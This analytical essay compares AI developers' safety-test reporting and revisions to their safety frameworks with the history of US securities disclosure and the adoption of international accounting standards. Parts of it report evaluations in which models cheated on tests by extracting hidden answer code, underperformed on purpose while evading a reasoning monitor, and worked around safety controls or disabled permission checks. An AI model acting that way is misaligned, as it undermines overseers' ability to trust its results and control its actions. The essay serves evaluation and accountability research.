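OpenAI gives Astra five attempts at each flaw and pools the results. One attempt that gains full control earns all 16 flags, and Astra scores 100% on this measure. Anthropic also runs five trials, but it calculates its percentage from three chosen at random. It separately reports the average for a single trial, which was 11.8 of 16 flags for Mythos 5.1, or about 74%.

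Those two results look far apart, but they measure different things. Suppose a model gains full control in 60% of its attempts on every flaw and makes no progress in the rest. Its average score for a single attempt is 60%, but it has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 99% chance in five. Counting the best of five attempts therefore makes a model look more capable, whereas reporting the lowest of five tests in the earlier example made one look safer than it was. Counting the best attempt is sensible in a safety test because an attacker can also try repeatedly, but two companies' results can be compared only if both allow the same number of attempts.

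Conditions also differ within Anthropic's own results. The 11.8 flags come from runs in which the model made one uninterrupted attempt. In a second set of runs, the software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early.

A perfect score can also overstate what a model can do. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in through a different one from 2024, which it recalled from its training data. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated the result, and it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the training data ended. ExploitGym, another public test of the same skill, gives no credit for partial progress and counts only attacks through the intended flaw. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 42.4% on it.

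### Why the companies' levels do not fit on one scale

Each company turns its test results into a level that it defines itself.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, lower level | **High:** meaningful help for a novice to create a known severe threat | **CB-1:** significant help for people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it |
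| Biological and chemical, higher level | **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | **CB-2:** replaces the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon |
| Cyber, higher level | **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, *or* plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | **Tier 2:** runs complete operations autonomously, with new offensive capabilities and adaptive persistence |

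OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "CB-1" are not on a common scale. "Critical" is a high level that OpenAI uses for several kinds of risk, while "CB-1" is the lower of Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to "CB-1" is "High", but the two still differ. "CB-1" concerns help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model that could help a biology graduate, but not someone with no training, might therefore reach "CB-1" without reaching "High".

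The cyber levels are easier to misread. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, below Tier 2. Astra may be more dangerous in cyberattacks, but the labels do not establish this. A model is Critical if it meets either of OpenAI's two conditions, while Anthropic's definition of Tier 2 combines several. A model that could break into hardened systems on its own, but could not adapt once defenders responded, would be Critical for OpenAI and could still fall short of Tier 2.

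How well the tests support the Critical label also depends on what counts as "hardened". OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents but no technical advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra, but without access to the public internet. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both accounts can be accurate, since the tools and probably the targets differed, but OpenAI's supports the Critical label more strongly.

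Google uses a third set of terms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to "Critical Capability Levels" and "Tracked Capability Levels", and Google also uses lower "alert thresholds". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents, reports on its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* page that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber risk but not the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3.1 Pro is older than Astra and Mythos 5.1, so its lower level isn't evidence that Google's current models are safer.

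For its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also asked a different question, which was how far AI could reduce the cost of high-impact cyberattacks. It studied several past attacks and worked with experts to estimate what each step had cost. A model could score highly on this approach by making familiar attacks much cheaper, without doing anything new or working alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Google for not naming the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3 Pro, since known testers could at least confirm the basic facts.

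Each level triggers safeguards under the company's own framework, so a reader can still check whether a company that announced a level also announced the safeguards that go with it.

Comparing a single company's results over time is also hard. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It has also retired the tests it used to decide whether a model was "High" in cybersecurity, because the newest models do too well on them for the scores to be informative. These changes are reasonable when models improve quickly, but they leave readers with few scores they can track from one model to the next.

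### Two harnesses, 37 points apart

Small changes in method can have much larger effects than these. The clearest examples come from two measures of general capability, rather than danger, for which the testers published results under more than one method.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of machine intelligence. The model gets no instructions, so it has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, and then win in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and scores the model by comparing its number of actions with theirs.

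According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, in results released on the same day. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. Under the other, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the history when it grows too long.

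Astra's score depended more on whether it retained its reasoning between moves than on its reasoning setting. It scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with the reasoning setting turned off, but 62.7% under the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, because a model that retains its reasoning does not have to work out the game again at every move.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that customers get.

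ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, but accepts that OpenAI's question is also worth asking. It now publishes both results, clearly labeled. There is a strong argument for doing the same in safety reports, because a common harness lets readers compare companies, while a harness built for one model better shows the most that model can do, which is what matters if someone wants to misuse it.

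Labelling a score with the harness that produced it helps only if people who cite the score include the label. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from a different harness, called Standard. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

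### Eleven hours or 270

The second example concerns the "50% time horizon", a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need, however long the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then had to decide what those attempts were worth:

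| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure for the same model on the same tasks is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle interval extends up to about five and a half years of full-time work.

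Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are designed to take a person 16 hours or more.

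METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. If a company published only "11.3 hours, measured by an independent evaluator", the statement would be true but would omit most of what METR learned.

METR also discloses that its independence was limited, because its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

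Two companies' models are not necessarily comparable even when the same outside evaluator has assessed both. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, it relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview and benchmark scores that the company supplied. It added three small tests of its own over ten working days and gave no time horizon. Although METR evaluated both companies' models, readers cannot use its findings to rank them.

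Models may also learn to score below their ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with almost all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly, though it has not shown that Astra underperforms unprompted. A common test would not solve this problem, because a model could still underperform even if every developer ran the test identically.

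### Promises that change without notice

Readers can hold a company to its own framework, as the Midas Project tried to do with OpenAI, only if they know when its promises have changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often companies disclose such changes in their own announcements.

Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Those pairs come from seven developers, because the other five had not yet published a second labelled version. Zhu counts a change as material if it affects, for example, what a commitment covers, how strongly it binds the company, or what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

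Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. If the account did not mention the change at all, it was silent. If it mentioned the type of commitment but not what had happened to it, the change was partially announced. The "silent revision rate" has a strict and a lenient form:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
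- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. Counting both groups gives a strict rate of 64% (252 ÷ 392). Counting only the silent changes gives a lenient rate of 30% (118 ÷ 392).

Readers can miss changes like the one Google DeepMind made to its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version included a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version included only a substantial acceleration from historical rates, while the company described its capability levels as "sharpened" when it announced the changes.

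The 64% excludes revisions at both extremes of disclosure. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, so Zhu scored those five as fully disclosed and left them out of the figure. xAI's four revisions have no rate because the company published no account of any of them.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The frameworks gained 173 new commitments too, and including these lowers the share to about 48% of all material changes. Under the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened.

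The study's main weakness is that no second person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and the repeat checks, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreement on whether a company had announced a change was below the level usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial. On that sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the finding that companies leave many changes unexplained looks fairly secure.

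SB 53 does not close this gap, because the justification it requires can explain the general aim of a revision without listing what changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are far too few to show the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, since the company already has both texts, and would not require agreement on how to test a model.

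Readers also need access to the old texts. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets SB 53 and European rules. Anthropic keeps a list of changes to the framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the list against them.

### Scoring the reports

Researchers have tried to make these documents comparable by scoring them against checklists. The scores are easy to rank, but what they measure varies.

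The Foundation Model Transparency Index records whether a developer discloses particular categories of information, so a company that describes a poor test in full can outscore one that runs a good test but keeps the details private. According to Zhu's summary, the index found that transparency improved at first and then declined, which suggests that voluntary disclosure does not steadily increase as an industry matures. Zhu also cites a study of 32,111 model cards (the short documents that accompany many published models) that found developers filled them in very unevenly.

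Lily Stelling and colleagues score the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. This comes closer to judging quality because it assesses what companies promise to do about risk. However, it does not cover system cards, so a company can score well for its plan even if it doesn't follow it. Each score applies to one version of a framework and goes out of date when the company revises the framework.

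Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) presents developers' tests side by side, listing what each set covers and which details of its method the company published. The entry for one set of cyber tests lists eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using them and avoiding detection. The comparison helps a reader see which subjects a company left out, but tests with matching entries can still differ in their harnesses and numbers of attempts.

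STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, covers individual tests. It checks whether a report includes the details a reader needs to interpret a result, such as how the developer ran the test and how people performed on it. It too mainly measures whether information is present, but the information is more useful. A report could satisfy every item and still describe a weak test, though an expert could then see that it was weak.

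Of these approaches, a checklist for individual tests would most improve the comparisons between Astra and Mythos 5.1. It could have required both companies to state how they treated refusals and which version of the model produced each score, though this would not have made their virology scores equivalent.

### Models used only inside the company

System cards reveal little about models that a company keeps for its own use. SB 53 covers these models through confidential summaries to the state, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither specifies what information companies should give. They propose a list in four parts:

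- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to the public ones, their scores on a few public tests of programming and AI research, and their share of the computing power the company uses to run models.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to make them evade that monitoring.
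- **Governance:** which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

The proposal covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, even if customers can also use them. This is sensible because a model that writes a company's training code poses the same internal risk whether or not the company also sells access to it.

Companies have reason to object, because details of how they use computing power could reveal their plans and details of their monitoring could help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short or delayed summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outside experts. They also propose that companies report test scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

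The items that require a quantity would help readers most. Companies could answer "What safety mitigations are in place" with the general language they already use in their frameworks, but an auditor could check the share of changes that a person reviewed. Companies would still need common definitions, for example of what counts as one change or as a review. The proposed test scores would have the same problem with harnesses as ARC-AGI-3, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high on the named tests for the results to be informative.

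OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some figures based on internal use. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its earlier model, Sol. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or started other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. OpenAI's figure is relative while Anthropic's is an absolute rate, and the companies used different monitors to look for different behaviour.

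## Securities disclosure in the United States since 1933

American companies once had much the same freedom over their accounts that AI developers now have over their safety tests. Before 1934, no federal law required a company already trading on a stock exchange to publish accounts, and companies that did so chose their own methods. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Binz and Graham, 2022) found that 38% of its sample of industrial companies on the New York Stock Exchange in the 1930s left sales revenue out of their accounts. State laws did little to help because a company could reincorporate in a state with looser rules. The exchange had its own rules but enforced them weakly.

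### A regime built in layers

Congress first required companies to disclose specific items and undergo an audit. Common accounting methods came later, and for almost seventy years nobody outside the accounting profession routinely checked the auditors.

| Year | Layer | Support it strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Companies selling new securities to the public must register them, answer a fixed list of items and supply certified accounts | Uniform format, outside checking |
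| 1934 | Companies already on an exchange must file regular reports with audited accounts; a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can prescribe accounting methods and take offenders to court | Uniform format, outside checking |
| 1939 | A committee of accountants issues its first bulletin on accounting methods | Common measure |
| 1964 | The 1934 rules extend to larger companies whose shares trade "over the counter", through dealers instead of an exchange | None; more companies covered |
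| 1973 | The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent body, takes over the writing of standards | Common measure |
| 2002 | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act creates a board to inspect auditors, and requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years | Outside checking |
| 2003 | Regulation G sets conditions for profit figures that companies define themselves | Common measure, in part |

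Securities law imposed liability for false statements from the start. The 1934 Act let investors who had relied on a misleading report sue for damages and put the burden of proof on the company. According to figures that Binz and Graham quote, in its first four years the SEC obtained 288 permanent injunctions against 657 firms and individuals, while the Justice Department secured 403 criminal convictions. SB 53, by contrast, caps its penalties and lets only the Attorney General seek them.

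The rules on accounting methods were much looser. In 1934 the accountants' professional body recommended six broad principles, but companies decided how to apply them, and the SEC mostly accepted the methods that accountants already used. Even so, *Financial Reporting Effects of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act* reports strong evidence that the Act made the accounting of similar companies more alike, but no such evidence for dissimilar companies. An investor could therefore compare two steelmakers more easily, but not necessarily a steelmaker and a grocer. Earnings announcements by leading companies also came to affect other companies in their industries more.

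Accounting standards still leave companies some choice. Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $10, later buys an identical one for $14, and then sells one for $20. Its profit is $10 if it assumes it sold the older lamp and $6 if it assumes it sold the newer one. American rules allow either assumption, but the shop has to disclose which it uses, so analysts can adjust for the difference. Accounting standards often work this way, permitting a few methods and requiring companies to name the one they use. For AI tests, a short list of permitted methods would be easier to agree on than a single method.

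### Did the early laws help investors?

*Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (Stigler, 1964) was the first well-known attempt to test the 1933 Act. Stigler compared larger issues of new industrial shares from 1923–28 with those from 1949–55, tracking each share's price relative to the market for five years.

Buyers did badly in both periods. After one year, the average new share from the 1920s was worth 81.9% of what it would have been had it kept pace with the market, compared with 81.6% for the 1950s. After three years, the 1950s shares were well ahead, by 72.6% to 56.2%, but Stigler gave this little weight because a third of the 1920s issues dated from 1928, just before the crash. He concluded that registration "had no important effect on the quality of new securities sold to the public", as quoted in ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago.

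Average returns are a poor test of disclosure, however. In the earlier example, buyers cannot tell apart five products worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100, so they pay $60 for each. Their gains and losses range up to $40, but the average gain is zero. If disclosure reveals each product's value, every buyer pays the right price, and the average gain is still zero. The benefit is that the spread of gains and losses disappears.

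In Stigler's data, the standard deviation one year after issue fell from 43.7 points for shares from the 1920s to 23.9 for those from the 1950s. Stigler called this "most puzzling" and suggested that a different kind of company was selling shares. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 issues in 1923–27, but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. He thought the SEC had mainly kept young companies out of the market. Defenders of the law, including Irwin Friend and Edward Herman in a reply the same year, saw lower risk as a sign that investors were better protected.

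Simon (1989), in *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information*, returned to the spread with better controls, accounting for whether a company had sold shares before and whether a third party had appraised it. She used the spread of abnormal returns, meaning returns after allowing for the market, to measure how wrong buyers had been about what they bought, and found that it was significantly lower after the Act. Her controls weaken Stigler's explanation, since she did not simply lump new companies together with established ones. They can't rule it out, because the riskiest companies may have stopped trying to sell shares, and her study covers only shares that were sold.

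In 1973, George Benston tested the 1934 Act by comparing companies that had published their sales before the law required it with companies that had not. The law should have affected the second group more, and both groups had gone through the same Depression and recovery. Benston found no significant difference in how the two groups' risk or abnormal returns changed, and concluded that the Act had done investors little good.

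Binz and Graham used the same two groups but asked more narrowly whether investors reacted more strongly to a company's profits once the law was in force. Benston had looked at returns over long periods without separating good news from bad. If the secretive companies happened to have weak profits after 1934, their low returns would have looked like a failure of disclosure. Binz and Graham collected earnings announcements from the *Wall Street Journal* for 1930 to 1938 and measured how far each share price moved over three days for a given change in profit.

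After the Act, the reaction of share prices to profits grew by about 42% at companies that had withheld their sales figures and did not change at the others. A rise in profit equal to 10% of a company's assets lifted share prices in the first group by an estimated 1.7% before the Act and 2.4% after it. The reactions in the two groups had moved in parallel before 1935, which makes it more likely that the Act caused the difference.

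The reaction jumped in 1935 and then stayed roughly level, although 31% of companies still left out their sales that year and 13% did so in 1937. Newly disclosed sales figures therefore can't explain most of the change. It seems more likely that investors began to trust the profit figures that secretive companies had been publishing all along, because publishing false ones had become dangerous.

Two further comparisons fit this explanation. The effect was larger for companies based in states where the SEC brought more cases relative to business activity, and larger in mining, which accounted for 41 of the 83 cases that Binz and Graham could assign to an industry. The mining result is weaker evidence because mining companies may differ from others in many ways besides how often the SEC sued them. Binz and Graham attribute their main finding to reporting and enforcement together and do not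 try to separate the two. Europe's later switch to international accounting standards offers a better chance to do so, because only some countries strengthened enforcement at the same time. Binz and Graham also do not measure the law's costs, so their results don't show that it was worthwhile.

The audit requirement probably contributed less than one might expect, because 92% of the companies that published accounts before the Act already had them audited. Another study that Binz and Graham summarise found that the Act did not substantially change how often auditors reported, what they wrote or how informative their reports were.

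In the working paper *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, Zhao, Li and Xu compare companies in a similar way and find that share prices fluctuated less after the Act, especially at companies with poor disclosure beforehand. They attribute this to less manipulation. The finding agrees with Simon's on new issues, though it too concerns a law that introduced disclosure, liability and a new regulator together.

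### The extension to smaller companies in 1964

According to Binz and Graham's summary, the Securities Acts Amendments of 1964 extended the same disclosure rules to over-the-counter companies with more than $1 million in assets and more than 500 shareholders. This gave researchers a second chance to study the rules, because they could compare these companies with exchange-listed companies, which had followed the rules since the 1930s.

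Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that the companies most affected earned abnormal returns of about 3.5% in the few weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. This is better evidence of a benefit to shareholders than anything from the 1930s, because the window is short and different companies complied at different times. But it does not isolate the effect of disclosure, because the amendments also added rules on shareholder votes and on trading by insiders, either of which could have made the shares more attractive.

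It is also unclear how much new information the law produced. Battalio and colleagues, whose work Binz and Graham describe, found that most of the affected companies had already been filing accounts with the dealers' own association, and that more companies moved to the New York Stock Exchange afterwards, which benefited the exchange. If investors already had the accounts, they may have been paying for stronger legal backing, which would fit what happened in 1935.

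The drawbacks of mandatory disclosure were clearer in 1999, when the remaining companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small companies, had to start filing with the SEC or leave. Many left. Bushee and Leuz found that those that stayed had positive stock returns and lasting improvements in how easily investors could trade their shares. A mandate can therefore improve the average quality of reporting partly by driving the companies with the worst reporting out of public view.

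### Profits that companies define for themselves

Companies regained some of their old freedom by publishing a second profit figure alongside the official one. The official figure must follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Profits calculated any other way are called "non-GAAP" or "adjusted" earnings, and they are the closest equivalent in securities law to a safety test that an AI developer designs for itself.

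Suppose two companies each have $100 million in revenue and $80 million in ordinary running costs. Each also spends $15 million to close a factory and gives its employees $10 million in shares. Under the official accounting rules, each has lost $5 million. The first company leaves out both the factory and the shares and announces an adjusted profit of $20 million. The second leaves out only the factory and announces $10 million. Neither has made a false statement, but anyone who compares the adjusted figures will think the first company earns twice as much.

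Companies can have good reason to adjust the earnings they report. The cost of closing a factory, for example, may not recur, so excluding it can give investors a better guide to next year's profit. But managers usually decide what to exclude when they already know the results, so they can also choose whatever makes the year look best. In January 2002 the SEC brought its first case over adjusted earnings, against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts. The company had announced that its earnings excluded a one-time charge but had not disclosed that they included a one-time gain, which made a disappointing quarter look good.

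A year later, the SEC adopted Regulation G under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires a company that publishes adjusted earnings to give the closest official figure as well, with a reconciliation, a list of the amounts that lead from one to the other. It does not ban adjusted earnings or define them. The first company in the example would have to show that it started from a loss of $5 million, added back $15 million for the factory and $10 million for the employees' shares, and arrived at $20 million. A reader who thinks that paying employees in shares is a real cost can subtract the $10 million and get the same figure as for the second company.

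A companion rule for documents filed with the SEC requires companies to present the official figure at least as prominently as the adjusted one. It also bars them from calling a cost non-recurring if a similar one arose in the past two years or is likely to arise in the next two.

Companies still publish adjusted earnings, and they now routinely reconcile them to figures prepared under standard accounting rules, as Regulation G requires. Disputes have shifted to what a company may leave out. In 2016 the SEC's staff published guidance warning that an adjusted figure could mislead even with a reconciliation, for example if it excluded normal cash operating costs, or removed unusual losses but kept unusual gains. Regulation G thus let readers who work through the reconciliations see companies' choices, but it did not make the headline figures comparable.

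Much of this could apply to AI, but a reconciliation has to start from an official figure, and safety tests have none. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show how reconciliation might work where a common harness exists. A developer could advertise the score from its preferred settings if it also gave the score from the standard harness and explained what had changed. Where no common harness exists, a law could at least require that when a developer alters a test, it publish scores from both the old and new versions once, as Anthropic did when it updated its virology test.

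### Checking the auditors and questioning the companies

An audit's reliability depends on the auditor, whom the audited company pays. Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. After accounting frauds led to the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act assigned these reviews to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Its inspectors examine a selection of audits every year at firms with more than 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years at smaller ones.

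Hundreds of Chinese companies sold shares in New York, but for years China did not let American inspectors examine audit firms on the mainland or in Hong Kong. Accounts were therefore labeled "audited" whether or not the auditor was subject to American inspection. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to stop trading in the shares of companies whose auditors could not be inspected, and the inspectors gained access two years later. Their first reports, on two large firms, described serious deficiencies in most of the audits they had examined. Inspectors tend to pick difficult audits, so these results don't show how common poor audits were, but the deficiencies had not been reported before the inspections.

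SEC staff check whether a company has disclosed enough. A reviewer who finds a filing vague or inconsistent writes the company a "comment letter" asking, for instance, why it left a cost out of adjusted earnings. The company has to answer, and sometimes amends the filing. Since 2005 the SEC has published these exchanges once a review is over, so other companies can see which explanations the staff accepted.

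SB 53 does not require any official to routinely read each transparency report and ask how many times the developer ran a test. Letters asking such questions would cost far less than an inspection programme, but the staff writing them would need to understand the tests well enough to notice what a report leaves out.

### AI risks in annual reports

Most of a company's annual report to the SEC follows detailed rules, but the company decides what to write in the "risk factors" section, which must describe the main risks to the business. A risk is material, and belongs in the section, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. The rule gives a heading and a general test, much as SB 53 does for safety frameworks. Thousands of reports now mention AI in their risk factors.

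Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In a sample they read closely, legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many of the statements were generic or gave no detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

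They also found that 26% of all companies mention AI as a risk but not when describing their business. Some of these companies may fear competitors or criminals who use AI. Others have probably copied a warning their lawyers consider safe, since a company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but hardly ever for listing an unnecessary one. Packaged food makers reasoned the same way when they began to declare sesame.

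Before 2011, companies that warned of cyberattacks in their disclosures were more likely to suffer one later, so the warnings carried some information. The SEC then issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks, and companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. As a result, the warnings became less closely linked to later attacks and less useful for telling companies apart.

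*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) recounts that history and then compares what companies wrote about AI with what happened afterward. Of the 9,001 incidents the researchers gathered in which AI systems had caused harm, 1,901 involved a company with SEC filings from both before and after the event. The researchers sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, using Claude models for most of the coding and human coders to check samples. An incident counts as covered if the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and still did so in its next filing.

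In half of the cases, the company mentioned the type of risk neither before nor after. The share disclosed varied a great deal with who bore the harm:

- Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, false answers and security flaws.
- They did so for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, surveillance and damage to the press.

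In November 2024, Google's chatbot told a student to die. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of risk both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but no filing mentioned that type of risk.

The share of incidents whose type of risk went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a single general sentence about AI counts as a warning, and almost half of the valid matches rest on such sentences. Some of the decline must therefore come from the spread of standard warnings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe. Only 1% of incidents led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

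Investors may still find these sections useful. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a study which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk. Their own study covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it leaves out some of the most important developers. One of these, OpenAI, had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

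A safety disclosure rule that gave companies no choice of measure had better results. Since 2010, American mine operators have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, and injuries fell after the requirement began. Those records consist largely of violations that federal inspectors have found, so a company cannot pick a flattering measure or write a general paragraph instead.

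### What investors can do that the public cannot

An investor who dislikes what a company discloses can sell the shares within seconds and at little cost. If enough investors sell, the price falls, which gives the company's managers, who often own shares themselves, a strong reason to respond. By contrast, someone who lives near a factory can't easily move house, and someone at risk from an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no shares to sell.

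Prices also let most investors get much of the benefit of disclosure without reading the filings. A few thousand analysts and fund managers study them and trade on what they learn, so the price everyone else pays comes to reflect their judgement. No comparable figure reflects what experts conclude from a system card, so members of the public have to read it, trust someone else's summary or go without.

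Investors also find out fairly soon whether they judged a company correctly. Listed American companies publish results every quarter, and analysts who were too trusting lose money and can adjust. Repeated feedback of this kind helped the players in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game, but readers of reports on catastrophic risk rarely get it.

But investors use these advantages to protect their money. A share price reflects the danger a company's AI poses to other people only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The Turkish news sites lost most of the visitors Google's search engine had sent them, and Alphabet's shareholders had little reason to ask about it.

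## The switch to international accounting standards

Around 2005, seventy years after the first American securities laws, many countries began requiring listed companies to follow the same accounting rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Only some of these countries began to police companies' accounts more strictly at the same time, so the switch came closer to an experiment that could separate the effect of the rules from the effect of enforcing them.

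Most of this variation arose in the European Union. A 2002 regulation required most companies listed there to use IFRS for financial years beginning in 2005 or later. It also required governments to take "appropriate measures" to make companies comply, but did not specify any. Some countries created new agencies or gave existing ones more power, while others changed little.

Each of these countries already had a common measure in its national accounting standards, and the standards of the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Norway were close to IFRS. The switch therefore replaced many national measures with one international measure, which is a smaller step than agreeing on a measure for the first time.

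### Average gains

Most of the research is about liquidity, which is how cheaply and easily investors can trade a share. A common measure is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. If they can buy at $101 and sell at $99, the spread is 2% of the midpoint. Dealers widen the spread when they suspect that other traders know more about the company than they do, so more informative accounts should narrow it.

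*Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) compared more than 3,100 companies that had to adopt IFRS, in 26 countries, with companies that did not yet have to. Bid-ask spreads narrowed by an average of 0.12 percentage points around the switch, about 6% of the median spread beforehand. The share of days on which a stock did not trade fell by one percentage point.

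These gains appeared only in countries where enforcement was relatively strict and companies had good reasons to be transparent. They were also larger in the EU than elsewhere.

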